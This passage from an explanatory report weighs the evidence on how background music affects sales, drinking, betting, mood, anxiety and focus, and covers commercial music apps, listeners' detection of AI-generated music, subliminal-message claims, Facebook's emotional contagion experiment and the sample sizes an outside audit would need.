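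Retellings that change the details can also make the study look better supported than it is. RNZ describes a "recent study" in a German supermarket in which French wine outsold German wine by five to one. This is almost certainly the Leicester study, which had the same ratio, 40 to 8. Gambero Rosso places the 1999 study in a German wine shop.

Some related findings make such an effect more plausible. Areni and Kim (1993), in *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, alternated classical music and Top 40 hits in an American wine shop over two months. Customers spent more when classical music played, apparently because they chose more expensive bottles rather than more bottles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes laboratory work in which students were willing to pay more for a product after hearing music that matched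 it, especially if they had five seconds to decide instead of a minute.

A famous 1982 experiment by Gerald Gorn on music in advertising has not replicated well. FORRT's record of replications, *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, lists one failure and one mixed result. The latter was a weak effect for products that people don't think hard about and none for products that they do.

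In an article for The Conversation, North argues that music affects only shoppers who are undecided or unwilling to think about the purchase. That would explain why an effect appeared among matched bottles in a supermarket but not in a specialist shop. As with office work, though, such explanations are easy to find once the results are in.

### Pooling the experiments

Garlin and Owen (2006), in *Setting the tone with the tune*, combined 148 effects from 32 studies of background music in shops and similar places. They report "small-to-moderate, yet quite robust" effects on spending and other returns, how long people stay and how they feel.

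Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl (2017), in *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research*, give more detail. They pooled 66 experiments on music, scent and colour, with 15,621 people in total, and had no outside funding. Fewer than a quarter of those people contributed to any one of the results for music. The table compares music with no music, with their correlations also converted to d:

| Outcome | Effects | People | r | d |
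|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 11 | 2,441 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 |
| Pleasure | 12 | 2,489 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with the shop | 5 | 877 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Intentions and spending | 19 | 3,116 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The last row is the most relevant, but it combines what people spent with what they said they would do, such as buy something or come back. If d = 0.26 applied to spending alone, and baskets varied as much as in the earlier example, shops with music would sell 26% more than silent ones. A gain of that size should be obvious in any large trial.

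Publication bias may have inflated the pooled figures, since studies that find no effect of music are less likely to be published. Roschk and colleagues checked for this with a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished null results that would make a pooled effect statistically insignificant. It was 314 for intentions and spending, well above the conventional minimum of 105, but 77 for pleasure, only just above the minimum of 70.

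This test is weak because it assumes that the missing studies average out at zero, when some may have found that music put people off. It also doesn't estimate how much smaller the effect would be with those studies included, so an effect could pass easily and still be half the published size.

Results also vary a lot around the pooled average. The correlation with intentions and spending was 0.20 in services such as restaurants, 0.11 in shops and 0.02 online. A 2017 review by Michel, Baumann and Gayer, as described by Macquarie University, found similarly mixed results for mood, with many studies reporting no effect and some a negative one. Tempo did not significantly affect spending or length of stay in a more recent meta-analysis of hotels, restaurants and tourism by Trompeta and colleagues, cited by Malcman and colleagues.

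### The brand-fit trials

The biggest trials of music choice come from a collaboration with Soundtrack Your Brand. In *Effects of Brand-Fit Music on Consumer Behavior* (2017), Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Sporre tested playlists in 16 restaurants of one chain around Stockholm. Revenue was 9.1% higher when the playlist contained only songs that fitted the brand than when it contained songs that did not. According to Quartz, the four conditions were a mixture of hits and lesser-known songs that fitted the brand, only hits that fitted it, a random selection, and silence.

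Soundtrack Your Brand stood to gain from the result, since the main finding favours the service it sells. The company also provided the streaming platform and the method for choosing the songs. Daunfeldt's (2017) Swedish review of the field, *Musikens effekter på konsumenternas beteende*, describes a continuing research partnership between the company and HUI Research, his employer at the time. The economists published their work under their own names, whereas Muzak's research was usually not published this way.

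The 9.1% is also a gain over random hits, not over silence. On the company's own figures, random hits reduced sales by 4.3% compared with silence. Cansler (2017), writing for a restaurant trade site, concluded that no music is better than random popular music. If the two comparisons can be combined, well-chosen music increased sales by about 4% compared with silence (0.957 × 1.091 = 1.044). A restaurant that plays no music would then gain less than half of the advertised amount.

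The 1.8 million purchases make the estimate look more precise than it is, because they came from only 16 restaurants. A new competitor or roadworks outside one restaurant would affect thousands of sales together. Sales on the same day in the wine study were linked in a similar way.

Daunfeldt, Poppius and Rudholm (2019) offer a different explanation in a later paper, *Distraction and consumer behavior*. They also report on 16 fast-food restaurants over five months, apparently from the same trial. Familiar music reduced revenue by more than 4% compared with similar but unfamiliar music. They suggest that familiar songs distract people, who then consider fewer things to buy. This would also explain, without reference to brand, why random hits did worse than silence.

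*Effects of employees’ opportunities to influence in-store music on sales* (Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues, 2019) reports a 56-week experiment in eight Filippa K fashion shops in Stockholm. Sales were 6% lower in the shops where staff could influence the music through Soundtrack Your Brand's app. The staff preferred more intense songs, skipped a lot and disagreed with one another. Employees in the office study did better with their own stereos, but the music that suits staff may not be the best for sales. However, the result depends on comparing about four shops with four others, and it favours the central control that Soundtrack Your Brand sells.

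The company's most impressive result comes from its smallest experiment, which had just over 600 observations. It reports that sales at the clothing chain Gant were 37% higher with brand-fit music than with random music. Customers stayed only 1.6% longer, so they would have had to buy far more in almost the same time. An experiment this small can easily overestimate an effect.

A fair guess is that changing the music in an ordinary shop moves total sales by between nothing and 5%, and the direction is hard to predict. Badly chosen music may do worse than silence. These trials did not test whether a playlist for each customer would do better, since they played the same music to everyone in the shop at once.

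### Bars, food and betting

Music volume seems to affect how much people drink in bars. In *Sound level of environmental music and drinking behavior*, Guéguen and colleagues (2008) randomly varied the volume in two bars and watched 40 men drink beer. Louder music led the men to drink more and to finish each drink sooner. The study was small and included only men, but observers counted the drinks instead of asking the men how much they drank.

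People also finish a drink faster when the music is fast, according to an experiment by McElrea and Standing that Malcman and colleagues cite. Milliman found that slow music sold more alcohol. Both findings could be true, because the amount someone drinks is their speed multiplied by their time at the table, and tempo may push these in opposite directions. Fast music might sell more drinks in a bar with a crowd at the counter, while slow music might sell more in a restaurant with empty tables. Lyrics may also affect how much people drink. In another study cited by Malcman and colleagues, customers stayed longer and drank more when a bar played drinking songs instead of Top 40 hits or cartoon songs.

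Music may also affect what people eat. Biswas and colleagues, in *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy*, report two field experiments and several laboratory studies in which quiet music increased sales of healthy food compared with loud music or none. They attribute the effect to relaxation. A supermarket could use this finding to promote healthy food or less healthy food such as crisps.

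The clearest result in gambling comes from an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, cited by Malcman and colleagues, in which people placed bets faster with fast music than with slow music or none. Betting faster costs players money even if they don't raise their stakes. At single-zero roulette the house keeps 2.7% of each stake on average, so a player who makes 60 bets of £5 in an hour can expect to lose about £8. If music raised that to 72 bets, the expected loss would be nearly £10. Buelow and colleagues found that people made riskier decisions with background music than without it but performed no differently on the tasks, so it is unclear whether the extra risk left them worse off.

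## How strongly, and for how long, can music change mood and attention?

Psychologists directly measure whether people feel calmer or more cheerful, which sales records can't show. For decades they have deliberately changed people's moods, usually to study how mood affects memory or judgement. They report much larger effects than anyone has found in a shop, but they create unusually favourable conditions.

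### Mood-induction experiments

In a mood-induction experiment, researchers give people material meant to produce a certain mood and then ask how they feel. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, ran one online with 445 people. They first asked participants how cheerful and sad they felt, then randomly assigned them to seven groups, which received positive, negative or neutral material for eight minutes. Participants watched video clips for the first half. In the second half, they heard music while they either read statements about themselves, known as Velten statements after their originator, or closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. *How does this make you feel?*, a comparison of induction methods, gives "I've doubted that I'm a worthwhile person" as an example of a Velten statement.

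The neutral groups help show how much each kind of material changes mood. If happy material raises mood by half a standard deviation and sad material lowers it by the same amount, the two groups end up a full standard deviation apart, although each has moved only half that far.

Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The Manipulation of Affect*, pooled 874 samples with 53,509 people and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If that were the gap between an exposed group and a comparison group, a randomly chosen exposed person would be further in the intended direction than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 82% of the time, compared with 56% for the d of 0.2 in the earlier example. People reacted more strongly to negative than to positive material.

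Music is a middling way to change mood. *How does this make you feel?* reports that a 1990s meta-analysis by Westermann and colleagues found the strongest effects for films and stories, while an earlier comparison found music more effective than Velten statements. *Experimental inductions of emotional states and their effectiveness*, a review of nearly 250 studies, recommends films or stories for both elation and depression, and unexpected gifts for elation; music is not among its recommendations for either. Music may work better in combination, since a later series of studies found that pictures with music had a stronger effect than either alone.

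An average also hides people who don't respond at all. Clark's *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory* estimates that 30 to 50% of people don't respond to Velten statements.

### How quickly the mood fades

Researchers often ask about mood as soon as the material ends, when the effect should be near its peak. *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media* reports that the mood induced by films or a slide show faded quickly in the first two minutes and then more slowly, along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the time removes the same amount, so as much fades between the first and second minutes as between the eighth and sixteenth. Arousal faded faster than valence. If music behaves like film, a shopper who feels energised by a song will lose much of that energy within a few minutes of the song ending.

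Leaving the music on helps sustain its effect on mood, but not at full strength. *Emotional Induction Through Music* describes an experiment in which happy or sad music played throughout a 90-minute session while people did a memory task. Their moods weakened over the session, but the groups still differed. Muzak's programmers had assumed that the effect of continuous music would wear off, and they seem to have been partly right about mood.

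### Do people just say what the experimenter wants to hear?

People who have just read gloomy statements while listening to slow music can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some procedures even tell them which mood to enter. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues measured participants' tendency to give socially desirable answers, which is one way to check whether people are reporting the mood they think the researcher wants.

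Another way to check for demand effects is to measure outcomes that are hard to fake. Clark reports that Velten statements mimic the effects of natural low mood on a wide range of measures, and that people would probably struggle to fake some of these effects. This fits the earlier finding that people count faster after happy music. So demand effects probably account for some, but not all, of the figure of 1.32.

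*What Do We Actually Measure as Music-Induced Emotions?* (Janowski and Chełkowska-Zacharewicz, 2019) reviewed 61 studies and found no confirmation that music produces very intense feelings or specific changes in the body. It suggests calling the response to music "affect" or "music emotions", because it does not seem to match people's emotional reactions to events in their lives.

Heart rate and sweat are crude measures of mood, and a person can feel somewhat better without much change in either. If these measures don't fully confirm what listeners report, that doesn't show that listeners are making their feelings up. The physiological data in the film study didn't fully confirm viewers' reports either, and hardly anyone doubts that films can make people sad.

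### Stress and anxiety

Trials of music for anxiety find smaller effects than mood-induction experiments do. *Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and cognitive performance*, a recent meta-analysis, reports effects as g, which is d corrected for small samples. Listening to music reduced people's anxiety at the time by 0.32 (95% range 0.18 to 0.45) across ten studies, and structured music programmes reduced it by 0.41 (0.27 to 0.55) across twelve. The ranges overlap so much that the programmes may be no better than ordinary listening. With an effect of 0.32, a random listener would be calmer than a random non-listener about 59% of the time.

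Reviews disagree about whether music reduces the physical signs of anxiety as well as the feeling. *The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety* (Mallik and Russo, 2022) cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Panteleeva and colleagues of people without a clinical condition. Music clearly reduced the anxiety people reported, but the fall in physiological signs was not statistically significant. Panteleeva and colleagues thought that differences between the studies and weak methods might explain the discrepancy. However, *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction* (Mullen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 review by de Witte and colleagues as evidence that music lowers heart rate and blood pressure as well as worry.

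### Music sold for calm

Both of those trials tested music from LUCID, a Canadian company. Listeners enter their current valence and arousal, and LUCID's software picks a sequence of tracks that starts near that mood and moves towards calm. Music therapists call this the iso principle, and Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for it is limited. The music also contained auditory beats. Two tones of slightly different pitch, such as 400 and 405 hertz, combine into a pulse of five beats per second, and the theory is that brain activity synchronises with this pulse.

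Mallik and Russo randomly assigned 163 people who took medication for anxiety to 24 minutes of music with beats, music alone, beats alone or pink noise, a steady hiss. Participants listened at home and rated their anxiety before and after. The table shows the average fall in points, separately for worry and for physical symptoms such as trembling:

| Usual anxiety and symptom | Music and beats | Music alone | Beats alone | Pink noise |
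|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: worry | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Moderate: physical | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| High: worry | 8.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| High: physical | 7.0 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

Anxiety fell in every group, including the people who heard only a hissing noise. Among the most anxious, the noise reduced worry as much as LUCID's full product did. Much of the calm that app users report after a session therefore comes from things other than the music, such as sitting still with closed eyes for 24 minutes.

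Mallik and Russo suspected demand effects, but argued that these could not explain why some groups improved more than others. This argument is only partly convincing, because participants could hear whether they had been given soothing music or a hiss, and those given music had more reason to expect to feel better.

The effect of the beats is hard to assess. Adding them to music seemed to help people with moderate anxiety, but among people with high anxiety, anxiety fell more on average with music alone. The second difference could easily be due to chance, and the first could be too, because each group had only about 20 people.

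Mullen and colleagues therefore tested the promising subgroup again. They screened 1,310 people and randomly assigned 144 with moderate anxiety to 12, 24 or 36 minutes of LUCID's music with beats, or to 24 minutes of pink noise. After 24 minutes, worry had fallen by 5.8 points with music and 2.8 with noise, and physical symptoms had fallen by 4.1 points with music and 0.7 with noise. Both differences correspond to an effect size (d) of about 0.7. Worry fell slightly less after 36 minutes than after 24, but negative feelings in general fell more after 36 minutes than after 12.

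This is better evidence than the first trial, but the comparison may exaggerate the music's effect, because music can seem soothing next to a sound that people can't stand for long. Mullen and colleagues had also planned a 36-minute noise group, but dropped it after a pilot in which only half of the people assigned to it stayed for the full time. One participant said the noise made them nauseous and dizzy. The pooled figure of 0.3 to 0.4 is probably a more reliable guide to what an ordinary listener would report.

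Neither trial shows that LUCID's personalisation helps, because nobody heard the same tracks in an unmatched order. Unlike Oldham's office workers, participants also couldn't choose their own music. In the first trial, people who liked intense and rebellious music became less calm than others. Perhaps the calm instrumental music didn't suit them, although the analysis seems to have included people who heard no music.

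LUCID supplied the music for both trials, and the paper on the second lists the company among its authors' affiliations. Researchers at another music company, Universal Music Group, were involved in a trial of 308 people reported in *Beating stress* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025). Music with beats reduced anxiety and improved mood, but the trial compared it with beats alone and a plain tone, not with music alone, so it can't show that the beats add anything to the music.

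### Music sold for focus

Claims about focus are easier to test, because people can do a task while they listen. Brain.fm, an American company, sells music with added amplitude modulation, a rapid variation in loudness. *Rapid modulation in music supports attention in listeners with attentional difficulties* (Woods, Sampaio and colleagues, 2024) tested this music with a deliberately boring task. Digits appeared on a screen about once a second, and participants had to press a key for every digit except zero. The researchers told them that the background music had nothing to do with the task, which should have reduced demand effects.

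In the first experiment, participants worked for about 20 minutes to a Brain.fm track, a slower track by another artist and pink noise, in varying orders. Of 160 people recruited, 83 passed the checks on headphones and volume. The Brain.fm track helped only when it came first. Only about a third of the 83 started with it, so this finding compares different people, and those who heard it first may have been better at the task anyway.

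Woods and colleagues then repeated the task with 34 people in a brain scanner and 40 wearing electrodes. The Brain.fm track produced more activity in networks involved in attention, and brain rhythms followed its flutter more closely. But participants did about equally well on the task whichever sound they heard.

The two tracks in these experiments also differed in tempo and instruments, so the last experiments used music identical except for the flutter. Among 82 people, those with more symptoms of ADHD did better over time with a flutter of 16 beats per second than with slower or faster ones. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and depended on a three-way interaction between flutter rate, time and symptoms. Another 93 people heard the 16-beat flutter at three strengths, and strength made no significant difference. The ADHD result is a reasonable lead for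 further research, but weak support for selling the music to everyone.

In the original paper, Woods, Sampaio and colleagues declared no competing interests. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they disclosed that Woods worked for Brain.fm and held options on its shares, and that another author had worked there and owned equity during the research.

The evidence for Endel's focus sounds is weak for other reasons. For *Measuring and Modeling the Effect of Audio on Human Focus* (2022), Haruvi, Kopito and colleagues sent headbands with brain sensors to 62 people and analysed data from 51. Each participant completed four one-hour sessions at home, one each with Endel, a Spotify focus playlist, an Apple focus playlist and silence. They spent the first half-hour on an activity they chose, such as work, reading or knitting. Average focus was about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale with Endel than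 in silence. Neither playlist differed significantly from silence.

Endel never did significantly better than Apple's playlist during the half-hour, and it beat Spotify's only 37% of the time. Endel produced the best session for 18 of the 51 people, Apple for 14, Spotify for 10 and silence for 9. If all four were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in four. Among people under 36, all three kinds of audio beat silence, while older people showed no benefit from any of them.

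The brain sensors also make the study's measure of focus look more objective than it is. Haruvi and colleagues trained software to predict, from the sensor readings, how focused people said they were, and its output correlated at 0.6 with their answers. So the study largely measured self-reported focus indirectly, in people who could hear whether anything was playing. It did not measure whether they got more done. Haruvi and colleagues all worked at Arctop, the company that makes the software.

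### AI-generated and human-composed music

These trials compared music with silence or noise, but a company that wants to replace composers cares more about whether AI music affects people as strongly as human music does. In *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) gave the same two briefs to the AI generator Suno and to a producer at Myndstream, the music company where Ray Chaudhuri works. One brief was for a calm instrumental to relieve anxiety, and the other was for an upbeat one to lift mood. They used Suno's first attempt at each.

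They played all four one-minute pieces to 152 people online. A third of the listeners saw correct labels saying which pieces were human and which were AI, a third saw the labels reversed, and a third saw none. After each piece, listeners rated how strongly they felt 14 emotions. They then chose the piece they preferred in each pair and the one that better produced the intended feeling. These are the totals across all three groups, leaving out people who made no clear choice:

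| Brief | Preferred AI | Preferred human | AI more effective | Human more effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 92 | 49 | 69 | 69 |
| Upbeat | 64 | 83 | 34 | 110 |

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri conclude that listeners preferred the AI music overall but found the human music more effective. Both are true of the totals, which combine two pairs of pieces with different results. Listeners preferred the AI piece in the calm pair, where the two pieces tied on effectiveness. Most preferred the human piece in the upbeat pair, which also accounts for all of the human music's lead in effectiveness.

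The human and Suno pieces differed less in their emotion ratings than in votes. Labels did not significantly affect the ratings, and listeners felt about equally relaxed after either calm piece. They felt more energetic after the human upbeat piece than after Suno's, except in the group with reversed labels.

Labelling the music as human-made or AI-made may have affected listeners' preferences, although the effect was not significant in the paper's statistical model. The calm AI piece won by 35 votes to 15 without labels and by 36 to 12 when listeners thought a human had made it. It lost by 22 to 21 when they knew AI had made it.

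The larger problem is that the study compared only two pairs of pieces. One unusually good human piece or one poor output from Suno can decide the result, however many people listen. The upbeat human piece was also faster than Suno's, at about 105 beats per minute compared with 91. Faster music tends to be more arousing, so the human piece might have felt more energetic regardless of who made it. A fairer test would match the tempo, use dozens of pieces from each source, and let the generator make several attempts, as a commercial service could do at little cost.

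A test published in July 2025 is also a poor guide to newer generators. The gap between how much people like music and how it affects them may last longer than any advantage human composers have. Almost twice as many people preferred Suno's calm piece as preferred the human one, but it was no better at calming them. A company that trained its generator on listeners' preferences could therefore produce music that people like more but that doesn't relax them any better.

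## Can listeners, or anyone else, detect the influence?

Trial participants know that somebody is testing music on them. Shoppers and app users may be unaware of the music, its origin, its effect or its purpose, and the evidence differs for each.

### Messages hidden in sound

The most extreme way to hide an influence is to make it impossible to see or hear. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey, each time for a third of a millisecond. Vokey's textbook chapter *Subliminal Messages* reports that he claimed popcorn sales rose by almost 58% and Coke sales by 18%. In 1962 he admitted making the study up. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that he called it "a gimmick" and that attempts to replicate it at the time failed.

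*Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, describes a real test that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran in 1958. The broadcaster told viewers of a popular Sunday-night programme about Vicary's study, then flashed "Phone Now" 352 times without revealing the message. Phone use did not rise. Nearly 500 viewers wrote in, and almost half said they had felt compelled to do something. Many had wanted to eat or drink, as Vicary's story would have led them to expect. According to Vokey, none of the letter writers guessed the real message.

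Hal Becker, an American engineer, brought the idea to shop music in the late 1970s. His "little black box" mixed the words "I am honest. I will not steal" into a store's background music at very low volume. Time's *Secret Voices* reports that about 50 department stores had installed it, and that one unnamed chain reportedly cut thefts by 37% in nine months. But a chain that buys an anti-theft device is probably taking other steps against theft too, and the claim includes no comparison with similar shops that didn't have the box.

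The box also repeated its seven-word message 9,000 times an hour, or two and a half times a second. That is about seven times the speed of ordinary speech, so shoppers might not have understood it even at full volume.

Whether a faint message could work depends on how faint it is. Psychologists distinguish the point at which people feel they are only guessing (the subjective threshold) from the lower point at which their guesses are no better than chance (the objective threshold). *Subliminal Self-Help* describes a 1984 experiment by Cheesman and Merikle in which a colour word appeared briefly before a patch of colour that people had to name. When they could see the word clearly, they named the patch about 95 milliseconds faster if the word matched it. When the word appeared more briefly, they felt they were guessing it but were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A matching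 word still made them about 40 milliseconds faster. When their guesses fell to chance, this advantage almost disappeared.

So people can respond to things they don't think they saw, but naming a colour 40 milliseconds faster is a much smaller change than becoming honest. Commercial self-help tapes don't seem to have even that small an effect. They play music or the sound of surf over messages such as "I am a secure person", and Americans spent an estimated $50 million on them in 1987. Merikle analysed tapes from four companies and found no trace of speech. Because his equipment might have missed a very weak signal, he also asked people to distinguish a tape with messages from an otherwise identical one without them, and they couldn't. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski defended some subliminal effects in Skeptical Inquirer (1999), but they considered self-help tapes and backward messages ineffective.

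Many buyers were nevertheless convinced that the tapes worked. For *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Greenwald and colleagues investigated why by recruiting 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. They switched some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape had a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. After a month, neither tape had produced its claimed effect, but more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

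Participants' scores rose on both measures, whichever tape they used. Greenwald and colleagues call this a placebo effect, though people may also do better on a memory test the second time. An app that labels its music "Focus" presumably benefits from expectations in the same way.

In the early 1980s some American preachers warned that rock musicians were recording satanic messages backwards, and that these corrupted teenagers who heard them without knowing it. The Arkansas legislature passed a bill to put warning stickers on such records, then dropped it at about the time a local newspaper reported research by two Canadian psychologists, Vokey and Read. Their 1985 article, *Subliminal Messages*, describes experiments in which they played backward speech to 65 students. The students could tell a man's voice from a woman's 98.9% of the time, but a question from a statement only 52.1% of the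 time, which is no better than chance. When they sorted sentences into five categories, such as nursery rhymes, Christian and satanic, they got 19.4% right, compared with 20% by chance.

These tasks could have missed an unconscious influence, so Vokey and Read also tested spelling. Earlier research had found that people who hear a sentence such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" are more likely to write "reed" than "read" afterwards, even if they don't remember hearing the word. When the students heard such sentences backwards, their spelling did not change.

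The students did "hear" phrases such as "I saw Satan" in a backward reading of a Lewis Carroll poem once the researchers told them what to listen for. Most of those who heard one phrase said they had not noticed it the first five times they listened to the passage.

The evidence that audible music influences people who ignore it is much stronger than the evidence for inaudible speech, so a company that wants its influence to go unnoticed can play ordinary music to busy people. In the Tel Aviv restaurant, diners stayed 23 minutes longer with slow music than with fast music, and the owner did not need to hide it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a similar experiment with tones. People who were attending to something else reported hearing no tones. Afterwards they could not tell the sequences they had been played from new ones, but they liked the old ones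 more.

### Can people tell whether AI made the music?

Streaming services now receive huge amounts of AI music, but people rarely play it. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, Barmack (2026) reports that AI music makes up a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening.

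Deezer (2025) commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Music Business Worldwide reports that 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. Briefly's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* explains that people passed only if they judged all three songs correctly, so the 97% includes those who got two right.

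If participants had flipped a coin for each song, 12.5% would have judged all three correctly, but only 3% did. This could happen even if nobody heard any difference between AI and human music. If people assume that music is human unless something bothers them, and so call any given song AI one time in five, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, will judge all three correctly. Three songs are too few to show how well people would detect AI music in general.

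People who dislike AI music may not notice when they are hearing it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes three studies in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. Once they listened, they rated an AI song as highly as the same song labelled "human-made".

In the 2026 survey, 74% of people who used streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) compares this with Deezer's own records, in which nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October had at least one such track. The survey covered users of many services, while the records cover people who had just switched to Deezer and may have unusually large or adventurous collections. Deezer's announcement nevertheless treats the gap as if the same people were wrong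 about their own playlists. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have AI music without thinking so, because 57% have some and at most 26% suspect it. That would still be a lot of people, although some of them might have only a single track they had forgotten.

### What automatic detectors miss

Services can't rely on uploaders to disclose AI use. Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that people submitted about a third of AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks as human-made. Deezer has instead used an automatic detector since January 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide, the company says the tool recognises fully AI-generated music from the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio.

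A detector built around known generators may miss a new one, and a test for fully AI-generated music won't settle how to classify a song in which a person sings over an AI backing track. Streaming services also can't check the sound that an app such as Endel generates on the listener's device, because no track is uploaded.

Detectors can also flag human music by mistake, and even a low error rate can make most warnings wrong if listeners rarely play AI music. Suppose a detector catches every AI track but also flags 1% of human ones. If half of 1,000 uploads are AI, it flags 500 tracks correctly and five wrongly. But if AI accounts for only five of every 1,000 plays, it flags those five and about ten plays of human music. About two-thirds of the warnings listeners saw would then be wrong, unless the service checked its popular songs by hand.

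The 57% figure is especially sensitive to such mistakes because it counts anyone with at least one flagged track. If a newcomer brings 500 human-made songs and the detector wrongly flags one song in 1,000, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is 5%. An auditor would need to know the detector's error rate on human music before giving much weight to Deezer's comparison.

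### Why people misjudge what moved them

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually can't observe the causes of their own choices. When asked for a reason, people name whatever cause seems plausible. They are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but otherwise they are often wrong.

In one test, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

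In another test, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs were meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

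When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of participants said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who were influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244% for different words, so for some words many more people reported an influence than had probably been influenced. The wine shoppers would score below 30% on this measure, since six reported an influence and the music probably changed at least 21 choices.

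Critics have objected to the statistics in some of this research, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that people did have some insight into their reasons. But the argument here requires only that such insight be unreliable. Shoppers are likely to overlook the influence of accordion music because it is easy to ignore and seems an unlikely reason to buy Bordeaux. People may also credit something that had no effect. Users of a focus app, for example, are likely to credit it for a productive morning even if it did nothing, because it is an obvious explanation. The women in the rug factory made the same mistake when they believed that music had raised their output.

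Researchers aren't much better at guessing what influences people. Nisbett and Wilson chose details they expected to influence people without being noticed. Most of these had no effect, while many details they expected to make no difference did influence people. A composer's confidence that a piece will calm people is therefore weak evidence that it will.

### Facebook's experiment on its users

Even a listener with perfect insight into their own feelings would not know what a company was trying to achieve. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a week-long experiment in January 2012 on 689,003 Facebook users, who did not know what the company was trying to achieve either.

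Software hid some of the friends' posts that contained at least one positive word from one group of users, and some that contained at least one negative word from another. Depending on the user, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the news feed at each viewing, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people, and the researchers counted the positive and negative words that users wrote themselves.

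When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words that people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and the share of negative words rose slightly. When it hid negative posts, the opposite happened. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 points, or one word in a thousand, would mean one fewer positive word roughly every five weeks. The paper gives the smallest of its four effects as d = 0.001, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic corresponds to about 0.01.

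Words are also an imperfect measure of mood, because people may match the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found a similar effect without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. This strengthens the case that emotional expression spreads online, but the study also relied on what people wrote.

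People wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A company that only wanted to keep people writing could therefore end up showing them more cheerful posts, without anyone there having decided to influence their mood.

Users may have known that Facebook selected what they saw, but the company did not tell them that it was testing their emotions that week. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the outcry over this and over the lack of meaningful outside ethics review. The journal's editor, Inder Verma, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The outcry came when the paper appeared, more than two years after the experiment.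 If Facebook had not published the results, users would have had little chance of discovering them.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor could check whether a service changes people's moods by randomly assigning people to hear either its tuned music or an untuned version. The test would need about 16/d² people per group, by the same rule as in the supermarket example.

With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach significance, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect, d, has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n = 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 16/d² people per group.

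| Effect size (d) | People per group | Chance that a random exposed person scores higher than a random unexposed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 51.4% |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 50.6% |

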